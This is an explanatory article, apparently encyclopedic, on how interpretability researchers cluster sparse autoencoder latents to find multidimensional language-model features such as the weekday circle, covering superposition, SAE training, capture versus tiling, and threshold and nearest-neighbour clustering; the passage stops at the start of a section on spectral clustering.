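# Clustering sparse autoencoder latents to find multidimensional features

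## Latents, multidimensional features and the search for them

Clustering sparse autoencoder latents is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Researchers use it to look for features that a language model represents in two or more dimensions. The standard example is the day of the week. In some models the seven days lie in order around a circle, which needs two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for breaking down a model's internal state, describes that state with single directions, so it splits the circle across several latents. By clustering, researchers try to find the latents that belong together without knowing beforehand what they will form.

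### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation, and later layers work from these vectors. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still like because it is small and open, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B.

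Interpreting activations one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most researchers therefore look at directions in activation space instead of single coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as described in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. If "this text is French" has one vector and "a quotation opens here" has another, then the activation for a French opening quotation mark is roughly the sum of the two, each scaled by how strongly it applies, plus whatever else the model represents about that token.

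A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model that can continue text on nearly any subject presumably represents more than 768 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network might represent more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was present only rarely, it stored more than two, in directions that were no longer mutually perpendicular.

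In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. This causes interference, because a feature that is present looks like a faint trace of every other feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to its own. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many features, since the number of directions that fit with every pair nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

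### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large unknown stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a very large number of activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers, one for each of its $m$ latents:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

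Here $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires if its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fire:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent $i$ has a decoder vector $d_i$ of length 1, which is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The number of latents, $m$, is called the dictionary size and is usually several times the number of dimensions of $x$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

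Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the method depends on it. With more latents than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a weighted sum, and the penalty favours those in which few latents fire. Ideally one would penalise the number of latents that fire, but that number changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The sum of their strengths is the common substitute. (This is also a reason for fixing the length of the decoder vectors at 1. Otherwise training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, and the penalty would fall without any gain in sparsity.)

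*Latent Terms* (2026) still defines SAEs by this two-term loss, though there are now several variants. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five designs on the same model. One of them, TopK, limits the number of active latents directly by keeping the encoder's $k$ largest values and setting the rest to zero.

The argument for reading a decoder vector as a concept is that if the model adds up sparse features along fixed directions, the sparsest description of its activations should use those same directions. The loss itself does not measure meaning, so researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires and at how its decoder vector affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and its direction makes further base64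 tokens more likely. Many of their latents can be interpreted this way, which is decent evidence for the hypothesis.

Finding meaningful latents with an SAE is weak evidence that every feature is a single direction. An SAE outputs a sum of fixed directions with non-negative weights, whatever shape the activations have. If it is trained on activations that lie on a circle, it will still return a set of directions, and some of them will look meaningful.

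A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is something the model represents. Much of the literature calls both "features", which is confusing here because an SAE may use many latents to represent one feature.

### Features with more than one dimension

Suppose a model had to store the day of the week along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7. Sunday and Monday would then be the two days furthest apart, although one follows the other. Seven separate directions, one for each day, would avoid that, but if those directions were perpendicular every day would be equally far from every other and the order of the week would be lost. A circle keeps the order. Number the days from 0 to 6 and put day $\alpha$ at

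$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

The distance between neighbouring days, including Sunday and Monday, is now 0.87, and the distance between days three steps apart is 1.95. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. This arrangement needs two dimensions, and neither coordinate means much without the other.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in $d$-dimensional space to each input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. The weekday feature, for example, is active on weekday tokens and assigns each of them a point in a plane. Here $d$ is the dimension of the feature, not of the activation, a distinction that the LessWrong post *one dimensional vs multi dimensional features* explains. The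 weekday feature has two dimensions even though it sits inside a vector of 768 numbers.

Superposition carries over with one change. Engels and colleagues propose that the activation for an input $t$ is

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

where each $f_i(t)$ is now a small vector instead of a single number, and each $V_i$ is a matrix that places the feature in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the subspaces of the others. Only a few features are active on any one input. If every feature is one-dimensional, each $V_i$ shrinks to a single vector and the older picture returns.

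Bhalla and colleagues start from much the same picture, in which each feature's values lie on a manifold, a curved low-dimensional shape such as the weekday circle, and a one-directional feature is the special case of a ray. They admit that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because it is still unknown whether real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition.

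The circle also led to an argument about the word "linear". Elhage and colleagues had defined a linear representation as one in which features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale as vectors do. He cares mainly about the second claim, which the weekday circle can satisfy. Engels and colleagues agree, and describe their features as linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace is not a line.

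### When two dimensions are really one feature

Engels and colleagues require a multidimensional feature to be irreducible, meaning it is neither separable nor a mixture. Without this requirement, any two unrelated one-dimensional features could be combined and counted as a two-dimensional feature.

A feature is separable if it splits into statistically independent parts, so that knowing one part gives no information about the other. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of place names. A model may well represent both on the same tokens, but if the two vary independently, a pair of one-dimensional features describes them completely. (The example is idealised, since towns are on land and their real latitudes and longitudes are therefore not quite independent.) The weekday circle does not split this way, because when the first coordinate is at its maximum the second must be zero,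 however the axes are rotated.

A feature counts as separable if any rotation of its axes makes its parts independent. A normally distributed cloud of points always has such a rotation, so it is reducible even when it looks tilted and correlated.

A feature is a mixture if it splits into parts that never occur together, at least one of which has a lower dimension than the whole. An example is dog breed, with one axis for each breed. On a token about poodles, only the poodle axis is nonzero. The breed feature is a list of separate yes-or-no features that exclude one another.

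Weekdays exclude one another too, but they share the space differently from breeds. With one axis per breed, every breed but one sits at exactly zero on any given axis. In the weekday plane, no axis belongs to a particular day, and a straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points. Under the strict definition, even two points on a line are enough for a mixture, so seven isolated points would count as one. Engels and colleagues note that real data may not satisfy either condition exactly, and they replace both with scores that measure how separable a feature is and how much of a mixture it is.

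Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature rather than a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. The definition of irreducibility does not require continuity, but finding it would strengthen the case for the circle.

The definition also leaves out what the model does with the feature, since it concerns only how the points are distributed. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative based on intervention, under which a subspace is reducible if its parts can be processed separately without changing the model's answers. They decided against it as their main definition because it needs a chosen set of prompts, and someone who has the right prompts already suspects what the feature is. The statistical definition allows an open-ended search, but a shape can pass its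 test even if the model never computes with it.

### From a speculation to a search

The idea that features might need several dimensions is about as old as the current work on superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* refers readers to an appendix on multidimensional features that, Olah later wrote, the team never published. The following year, Bricken and colleagues found that their one latent for base64 became three when they increased the dictionary size from 512 to 4,096, and many more at 16,384. Related latents also had decoder vectors at small angles to each other. They speculated that some features might be "feature manifolds", and that certain manifolds have no unique description in terms of finitely many one-dimensional features. That would explain why latents kept splitting as the dictionary grew.

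They suspected that another explanation for the clumps was more central, namely that latents with similar effects on the model's output have similar directions, whether or not the latents belong to one curved object. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict groups of nearly parallel decoder vectors. A tight cluster is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish that its latents belong to one curved object.

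Circles themselves were not new either. Earlier researchers had found them in small networks trained only on modular addition (clock arithmetic), and Adam Yedidia had found that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position form a helix. What Engels and colleagues added, in a paper they posted in May 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, was a way to search a whole SAE for such features. The search has four steps:

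1. Measure how similar the latents are, pair by pair. Engels and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a short account of the work by Bhalla and colleagues from the company where much of it took place, describes the other main option: record which latents fire on which activations and look for statistical dependence between them.
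2. Form clusters of similar latents. The decoder vectors of a cluster $C$ span a candidate subspace, the proposed home of one feature.
3. Rebuild the activations from each cluster alone. This means running many activations through the SAE, setting every latent outside the cluster to zero, and adding up what remains, $\sum_{i \in C} f_i(x)\, d_i$. Activations on which no latent in the cluster fires drop out.
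4. Screen the result. One projects the rebuilt points onto the directions in which they vary most and looks for a circle or some other shape by eye, or computes the scores for irreducibility. The circles of weekdays and months that Engels and colleagues report in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B came out of this step.

The third step, rebuilding each activation from the cluster's latents alone, is meant to remove unrelated information that can hide a circle. On the token "Monday", the model may represent the capital letter, the start of a sentence and the fact that the text is an email, as well as the day. If the cluster is good, the rebuilt activation contains only what the model represents about the day.

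None of the steps requires a list of weekdays or any other guess about which features the model has. But the first three steps produce clusters from any SAE, even one trained on a model with no multidimensional features, so the fourth step must distinguish real features from artifacts of the clustering.

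## Why one curved feature ends up spread over many latents

Clustering helps only if an SAE spreads a curved feature over several latents and those latents resemble one another in a way a program can measure. Engels and colleagues use the sparsity penalty to argue that both conditions hold. Bhalla and colleagues have since given a fuller account, in which spreading is one of several possible outcomes and how the latents resemble one another depends on the outcome.

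### The sparsity argument

If a feature's values lie on a circle, two latents whose decoder vectors span the circle's plane are enough for the SAE to reconstruct it well, because two coordinates specify any point in a plane.

Using two latents incurs a high sparsity penalty, though. When only one of them fires, the reconstruction lies on a single line, and it can be accurate only if the feature's value lies on that line too. If that were true of a large share of inputs, the feature would be a mixture in the sense defined above. An irreducible feature therefore needs both latents on nearly every input where it is active, and the penalty applies to both each time.

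Engels and colleagues conclude that an SAE with enough latents will usually learn many in the same plane, pointing in different directions, provided the feature is active often enough to justify them. Each point then has one or two latents close to it, and the rest can stay at zero. With many latents in the plane, neighbouring decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity, so a method that links similar vectors should put them in one cluster.

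For the unit circle one can work out the saving. Latents fire with non-negative strengths, so two latents that point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reach only a quarter of the plane. To rebuild the whole circle, the SAE has to move its offset $b_d$ to $(-1,-1)$. The latents then fire with strengths $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$, which add up to 2 on average. With $n \geq 3$ evenly spaced latents and no offset, every point is a combination of its two nearest latents, and the average total strength is

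$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

This comes to 1.27 for four latents, 1.03 for ten and 1.006 for twenty-four. It can never fall below 1, because vectors of length 1 with a total strength below 1 cannot add up to a vector of length 1. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few latents, and after that each extra one saves very little. (These are best cases. A real encoder, which is one matrix followed by a ReLU, can only approximate the ideal strengths.)

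The offset trick also works only if the circle is present in every input. A language model's SAE has the same $b_d$ for every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays. Two weekday latents that relied on an offset would have to fire on all the other tokens to cancel it. Without an offset, a circle around the origin needs at least three latents.

### Circles in toy data

Engels and colleagues checked the argument on points sampled evenly from one circle in two dimensions. They trained one SAE with 2 latents and another with 10, both with a penalty weight of 0.1. In the SAE with 2 latents, both fired on every point and the offset moved to recentre the circle, as in the calculation above. In the SAE with 10, the offset stayed close to zero, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on any one point.

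The positions of the ten vectors were arbitrary, because they would describe the circle equally well if all ten were rotated by the same angle. Two SAEs trained on the same circle can therefore learn different but equally correct latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the known problem that SAE training runs with different random starting points produce different dictionaries.

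Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ran a similar experiment with 4, 8 and 24 latents. Each latent fired on its own arc of the circle, and the arcs became shorter as the number of latents grew. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, which is about what the formula predicts. Even a tiny gain could matter in practice, because an SAE might use its latents to tile common features ever more finely and fail to represent rare ones.

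The same paper also reports that SAEs stopped tiling, and their loss levelled off early, when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2. The reason may be that a ReLU latent needs a threshold to fire on only a short arc of the circle, and no single threshold selects the same arc at every distance. For example, a latent that fires when a point's component along some direction exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of that direction at distance 1, 63 degrees at distance 2, and nothing at distance 0.5.

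The weekday circle in GPT-2 isn't a perfect circle either. Engels and colleagues found that the points they reconstructed from its cluster varied most along an "intensity" direction, which changes the radius, and they describe the whole shape as closer to a cone. The toy case without tiling may therefore resemble real activations more than the perfect circle does. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real models over-tile.

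The answer may also depend on the type of SAE. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of activation space in which a latent can fire for several SAE designs. For a ReLU SAE, and for JumpReLU, a variant that gives each latent a learned threshold, the region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if it is among the strongest few, so its region is a wedge. Moving a point straight outwards increases all the competing latents at about the same rate, so the same ones remain strongest. A TopK SAE could therefore tile a cone by angle where a ReLU SAE could not, but the toy experiments with a varying radius used only ReLU SAEs.

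### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of a few active features, each adding one point from its own manifold. They use this model to define precisely what it would mean for an SAE to recover one manifold from the sum, but they don't claim that networks follow it exactly.

A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the flat subspace that contains it. One number locates a point on a circle, but the subspace that contains the circle has two dimensions. A torus (the surface of a ring) needs two numbers to locate a point, and the version that Bhalla and colleagues use sits in four dimensions. An SAE adds up straight directions, so the dimension of the subspace, $k$, sets the number of latents it needs.

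An SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ if there is one fixed group $S^*$ of at most $k$ latents that rebuilds every point $p$ on it to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\| p - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i(p)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{M}$$

The same latents fire wherever the point is on the manifold. Their strengths change smoothly as the point moves, so they work as coordinates. The toy SAE with two latents represents its circle this way.

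With more than $k$ latents available, the SAE can use different latents in different regions instead of the same group everywhere. This is called tiling, and it has two forms. In the first, shattering, the sets of latents that fire in different regions hardly overlap. In the purest case, each region has a single latent, and moving along the manifold switches from one latent to the next. The number of latents then depends on the size of the manifold and very little on $k$. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

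In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the set of active latents changes gradually as the point moves along the manifold. Each region has more latents than necessary, and no group of $k$ latents accounts for the whole manifold. The total number of latents is often about ten times $k$.

An SAE can reach a low reconstruction error with any of these outcomes, so a researcher can't tell from its loss which one occurred and has to look at the latents.

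### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem that gives sufficient conditions for capture. It uses the coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its decoder vectors. Suppose that a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, that some group of $k$ latents spans exactly that subspace, that the reconstruction error on the manifold is small, and that

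$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

Then those $k$ latents alone rebuild the manifold, with an error of the same order as the original one.

The proof relies on a standard fact about sparse sums. If no two vectors in the dictionary are very similar, a sparse combination of latents outside the group can't closely approximate a combination of latents inside it. Any accurate, sparse reconstruction of a point on the manifold must therefore put nearly all its weight on the group, and the weight outside the group is at most a constant times the reconstruction error.

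For a feature in a plane, $k=2$ and the coherence must be below 1/3, so the lines along any two decoder vectors must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For $k=3$, the limits are 1/5 and 78.5 degrees.

These limits allow at most $k$ latents in a $k$-dimensional space. Among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two meet at 60 degrees or less, so their absolute cosine is at least 1/2. A third latent anywhere in the weekday plane therefore breaks the condition. In three dimensions, a fourth latent breaks it because some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 1/3. In general, any $k+1$ vectors in $k$ dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least $1/k$, which is more than $1/(2k-1)$ when $k$ is 2 or more. Ten latents spaced evenly around a circle far exceed the limit, since neighbours are 36 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.81.

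So the theorem guarantees capture only when the SAE has exactly as many latents in the subspace as the subspace has dimensions, and the sparsity argument gives a large SAE a reason to learn more. The condition also applies to the dictionary as a whole, so crowding around one feature removes the guarantee for all the others. In the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, thousands of latents have a neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.5. The theorem says nothing about any multidimensional feature in that dictionary. (It doesn't say that capture fails there either, since the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.)

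The theorem also differs from practice because Bhalla and colleagues prove it for an idealised decoder, in which a search procedure replaces the trained encoder. The procedure repeatedly picks the latent that best fits what is still unexplained. It can also give a latent a negative strength, so two latents are enough for a circle around the origin, while an ordinary SAE without an offset needs three.

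### A benchmark with 48 known manifolds

Testing which outcome trained SAEs reach requires data in which the manifolds are known. Bhalla and colleagues built such data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size, since otherwise the SAE would use its latents on the big shapes and treat the small ones as noise. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of a few manifolds, plus very slight noise.

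They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, about ten per manifold, on two million such points. They varied only the sparsity budget, the number of latents that may fire on one input, in nine steps from 3 to 25.

Their test of capture follows the definition closely. For each manifold, they took the inputs on which it was active and chose decoder vectors one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most of what remained of the manifold's true contribution. They then set every other latent to zero and measured how much of the contribution the chosen latents reconstructed. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that captures a circle should score close to 1 with two latents.

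Capture was best at a budget of about 4, and worse both below and above it. At the lowest budget, several manifolds shared the same latents, and the description of any one manifold was scattered over unrelated groups. At high budgets many redundant latents fired on each point, which is dilution. (Goodfire describes dilution as lying between shattering and capture. That is reasonable as a description of how far different points share latents, but in this experiment dilution came last, at the largest budgets.)

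The SAEs came closest to capturing the manifolds at a budget of 4, but the evidence for a peak in the middle is limited because 3 was the only smaller budget tested. Even at 4, the SAEs could not fully capture the manifolds. Each test input contained four manifolds, whose subspaces have between two and three dimensions on average, so capturing all four at once would take about ten active latents, and a budget of 4 allows only one per manifold. Hindupur and colleagues found a related limit in other synthetic data, where TopK SAEs had large errors on concepts with more dimensions than the budget allowed.

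Bhalla and colleagues could still sort latents by manifold from their firing patterns even when the capture score was poor. The sorting was cleanest at budgets of about 8 to 16, where capture had already fallen from its peak.

The benchmark is also an easier case than a language model. Its 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total, so they could fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping, although random placement makes them overlap anyway. The manifolds also appear independently of one another and equally often, unlike the topics in ordinary text.

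### SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Nobody has a list of this model's true manifolds, so they collected nine sets of texts that vary mainly in one respect. These included 150 sentences that state the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, 199 sentences that each name a year, and 420 sentences that combine a weekday with a time of day. They recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token of each text.

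They trained the five types of SAE on 500 million tokens from that layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Three types were the standard design, JumpReLU and TopK. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents, in which the smaller sets must also reconstruct the activations on their own. The main analysis used only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, which were 16 of the 25 listed.

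None of this produced compact capture on average. When Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, the explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

This test is less clean in a real model than in the benchmark, because what one feature contributed to an activation is unknown. For example, the weekday sentences also differ in the time of day, and some of the extra latents may describe that. The published curve is also an average over manifolds and SAE types, so some SAE could capture a single manifold well without this being visible in the curve. But effects like these are unlikely to produce the localized firing that the researchers saw in individual latents.

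When the strength of the ten most important latents in each SAE is plotted against the year, each latent responds to a limited part of the range, rising and falling smoothly and overlapping with its neighbours. Most of the SAEs had some latents that follow the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. On the temperature manifold, Goodfire reports a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Someone who read these labels one by one would probably take them for two separate topics.

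An SAE's design affects how its latents divide the space around the weekday manifold. The researchers sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the manifold, ran them through each SAE and coloured each point by the latent that fired most strongly. Every type of SAE had latents that responded more strongly to particular days, but the standard SAE divided the space with straight cuts and TopK divided it into angular sectors, as expected from the analysis by Hindupur and colleagues.

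Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The decoder vectors of different SAEs matched poorly, and so did their firing on random text. But on inputs from one particular manifold, the SAEs agreed closely in how they laid out the points. This is the same arbitrary rotation as in the toy circle, now seen in a real model. The shape that the latents describe together is much more stable across SAEs than the choice of latents, which is a good reason to look for groups.

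### What a clustering method has to cope with

If an SAE has captured a feature with a group of latents, those latents fire together. But their decoder vectors may be perpendicular, in which case their cosine similarity is zero, as it is for unrelated latents, and only their firing pattern connects them.

Shattering reverses the firing pattern, since the latents of one feature never fire on the same input. A method that looks for latents that fire together would split such a group completely. Treating every pair that never fires together as related would also fail, because nearly all pairs in a sparse dictionary fit that description. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in a thousand will fire together by chance on only about one token in a million. To recognise exclusion, a method needs a lot of data and some estimate of how often the two latents would fire together by chance.

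Dilution, which seems to be the usual case in language models, mixes the two patterns within one group. Suppose twelve latents sit at equal distances around a circle and each fires on a quarter of it, so that three fire at any point. Each latent sometimes fires together with the two nearest latents on each side and never with the other seven. The decoder vectors have a similar structure, with a cosine of 0.87 between neighbours, 0 between latents a quarter-turn apart and -1 between opposite ones. A clustering method has to follow a chain of neighbours around the circle, whether it compares directions or firing. If it required every latent in a cluster to resemble every other, it would split the circle into arcs.

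Years are even harder. Suppose one idealised latent fires on years ending in 7 and another on the 1980s. Over a century, each fires on ten years, and they share only 1987. Two independent latents would be expected to overlap by the same amount, so their firing on years alone gives no evidence that they belong together. The connection appears only in a larger sample of text, where both are zero on almost everything that isn't a year.

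## Grouping latents by the direction of their decoder vectors

Using decoder vectors to judge which latents belong together takes less computation than using other evidence, because the vectors are part of the trained SAE and a researcher can compare them without running any text through the language model. Several standard clustering algorithms work on them. For a curved feature, the most important difference between these algorithms is how they treat a group in which every latent resembles only its neighbours.

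### Cosine and angular similarity

The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors of length 1 is their dot product, $c_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$, and it depends only on the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between them. Angular similarity uses the angle itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi}$$

Angular similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. It ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity, so an algorithm that only compares similarities with each other or with a threshold gives the same result with either measure, as long as the threshold is converted (a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, or an angular similarity of 0.67). The choice of measure makes a large difference to spectral clustering, because it adds similarities up.

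Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.07 of zero, and in the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral 7B, 95% are within 0.03. Decoder vectors aren't random, but a cosine of 0.5 still suggests that two latents are related.

### The threshold graph

Engels and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the simplest algorithm:

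1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder vectors.
2. Build a similarity graph with one node per latent and an edge between every two latents, weighted by their cosine similarity.
3. Delete every edge whose weight is below a threshold $T$.
4. Take the connected components as clusters. Within a component, one can get from any latent to any other along the remaining edges, and no edge leads out of it.

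Two latents can share a component without resembling each other if a chain of similar latents connects them. Grouping latents this way is called single-linkage clustering. Engels and colleagues suggest a hierarchical version as a future improvement. It would find the components for every threshold in one run, but the components at any given threshold would be the same.

The chains can also connect unrelated latents. For example, a latent that fires on weekdays in email headers might have a decoder vector halfway between those of a weekday latent and a perpendicular email latent. Its cosine with each is 0.71, so at a threshold of 0.5 it merges the two clusters. A single latent can have a cosine of 0.5 with as many as four mutually perpendicular directions, since the squares of those cosines can add up to at most 1. A few latents like this could join a large part of the dictionary into one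 component. Raising the threshold removes these links, but it also breaks the chains that hold a curved feature together.

### How a ring of latents holds together

If the decoder vectors of $n$ latents are spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of $\cos(360°/n)$, and vectors on opposite sides have a cosine near -1.

| Latents in the ring | Cosine between neighbours | Cosine between the furthest pair | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
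|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | -0.81 | five isolated latents |
| 7 | 0.62 | -0.90 | one cluster |
| 10 | 0.81 | -1 | one cluster |

In the rings of seven and ten latents, most pairs are well below the threshold, and each ring forms a cluster only because each latent is linked to the next. The smallest ring that still forms a cluster has six latents, with neighbours exactly 60 degrees apart.

The search's success can depend on one or two latents that hardly affect the SAE's training. The formula for the average total strength on a unit circle gives 1.16 for five latents and 1.07 for seven. Without the two extra latents the clustering finds nothing, but training only weakly favors learning them, because they reduce the sparsity penalty on this feature by about 7%.

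Latents in real rings are also unevenly spaced. One gap of more than 60 degrees doesn't split the cluster, because the latents are still connected the other way around the ring. A second such gap splits it into two arcs. If each arc has at least two latents that aren't exactly opposite, both clusters span the correct plane, but each reconstructs only part of the circle, and a researcher who looks at the plots may not recognise either one.

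A feature with more dimensions needs more latents. Twelve latents placed at the corners of an icosahedron are spread evenly over a sphere, but neighbours have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, so the threshold that keeps a ring of six together puts all twelve in separate clusters.

### What a shared direction does to the cosines

The calculation so far assumes that the ring is centred on the origin. If the latents also have a direction in common, each decoder vector is a sum

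$$d_i = a\,u + b\,r_i, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $u$ is the shared direction, $r_i$ is the latent's own direction in the plane of the ring, and $u$ is perpendicular to that plane. All three vectors $d_i$, $u$ and $r_i$ have length 1. For two latents at an angle $\theta$ around the ring, the cosine becomes

$$c = a^2 + (1 - a^2)\cos\theta$$

The shared direction raises every cosine below 1, and the lowest ones most. With $a^2 = 0.5$, the cosine between neighbours in a ring of five rises from 0.31 to 0.65, and the cosine between opposite latents in a larger ring rises from -1 to 0. At a threshold of 0.5, a ring of five forms a single cluster once $a^2$ is above about 0.28. If $a^2$ is 0.75 or more, every pair passes the threshold, so the cluster no longer depends on chains of neighbours.

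Weekday latents probably share a direction. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* compares SAEs of several sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. The smallest has a single latent that fires on all weekday tokens. In a plot of the first two principal components (the directions in which a set of points varies most), this latent lies near the mean of the latents that larger SAEs learn for separate days. The plot alone is weak evidence, because anything unrelated to the differences between days could also land near the middle. But a latent can only add a positive multiple of one vector, so it can't improve the reconstruction of all seven days unless they share a component along that vector. Engels and colleagues also found an "intensity" direction in their own weekday cluster, which supports the same conclusion.

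This makes a weekday cluster easier to find, because it can survive with fewer latents than a centred circle would need. It also means that finding a weekday cluster doesn't prove the method can find circles in general.

A component shared by every decoder vector would raise the cosine similarity between them. If this component had length $a$, with $a^2 = 0.2$, unrelated latents would have a cosine of 0.2, and a pair whose cosine would otherwise be 0.38 would pass a threshold of 0.5. One can correct for this by subtracting the average decoder vector and rescaling the results to length 1 before comparing them. A method that uses only each latent's nearest neighbours wouldn't need the correction, because adding the same component to every vector doesn't change the ranking of the pairs.

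### The nearest-neighbour graph for Mistral 7B

The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B have 65,536 latents each, and they found it difficult to run spectral clustering, which they had used on GPT-2, on so many at once. They wrote a lighter version of the threshold graph instead:

1. From each latent, draw an edge to the two latents with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. Ignore the direction of the edges, so that two latents are linked if either is among the other's two nearest.
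3. Delete every edge with a cosine below 0.5.
4. Take the connected components as clusters.

The graph has at most 131,072 edges, compared with about 2.1 billion pairs of latents. In an evenly spaced ring, a latent's two nearest neighbours are the ones on either side, so the graph reproduces the ring exactly. Accidental bridges are also less common than in the full threshold graph, because each latent contributes only its two strongest links. A latent can still have more than two links if it is among the nearest neighbours of many others.

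The nearest-neighbour graph does badly when latents are bunched. For example, 18 latents might lie around a circle in six groups of three, with each group covering 10 degrees and the group centres 60 degrees apart. The gap between adjacent groups is 50 degrees, a cosine of 0.64, so the full threshold graph puts all 18 latents in one cluster. The nearest-neighbour graph links each latent only to the other two in its group, so it splits them into six clusters. An SAE that learned three slightly different latents for every weekday could produce this kind of pattern. Engels and colleagues report that the number of neighbours made little difference to whether they found the weekday cluster in Mistral, so the weekday latents in this SAE apparently weren't bunched so tightly.

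### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering uses all the similarities at once. It starts from a matrix $W$ of non-negative weights $w_{ij}$, one for each pair of latents. A second matrix, $D$, has the total weight of each latent's edges on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference $L = D - W$ is the graph Laplacian. If one assigns a number $f_i$ to each latent, then

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

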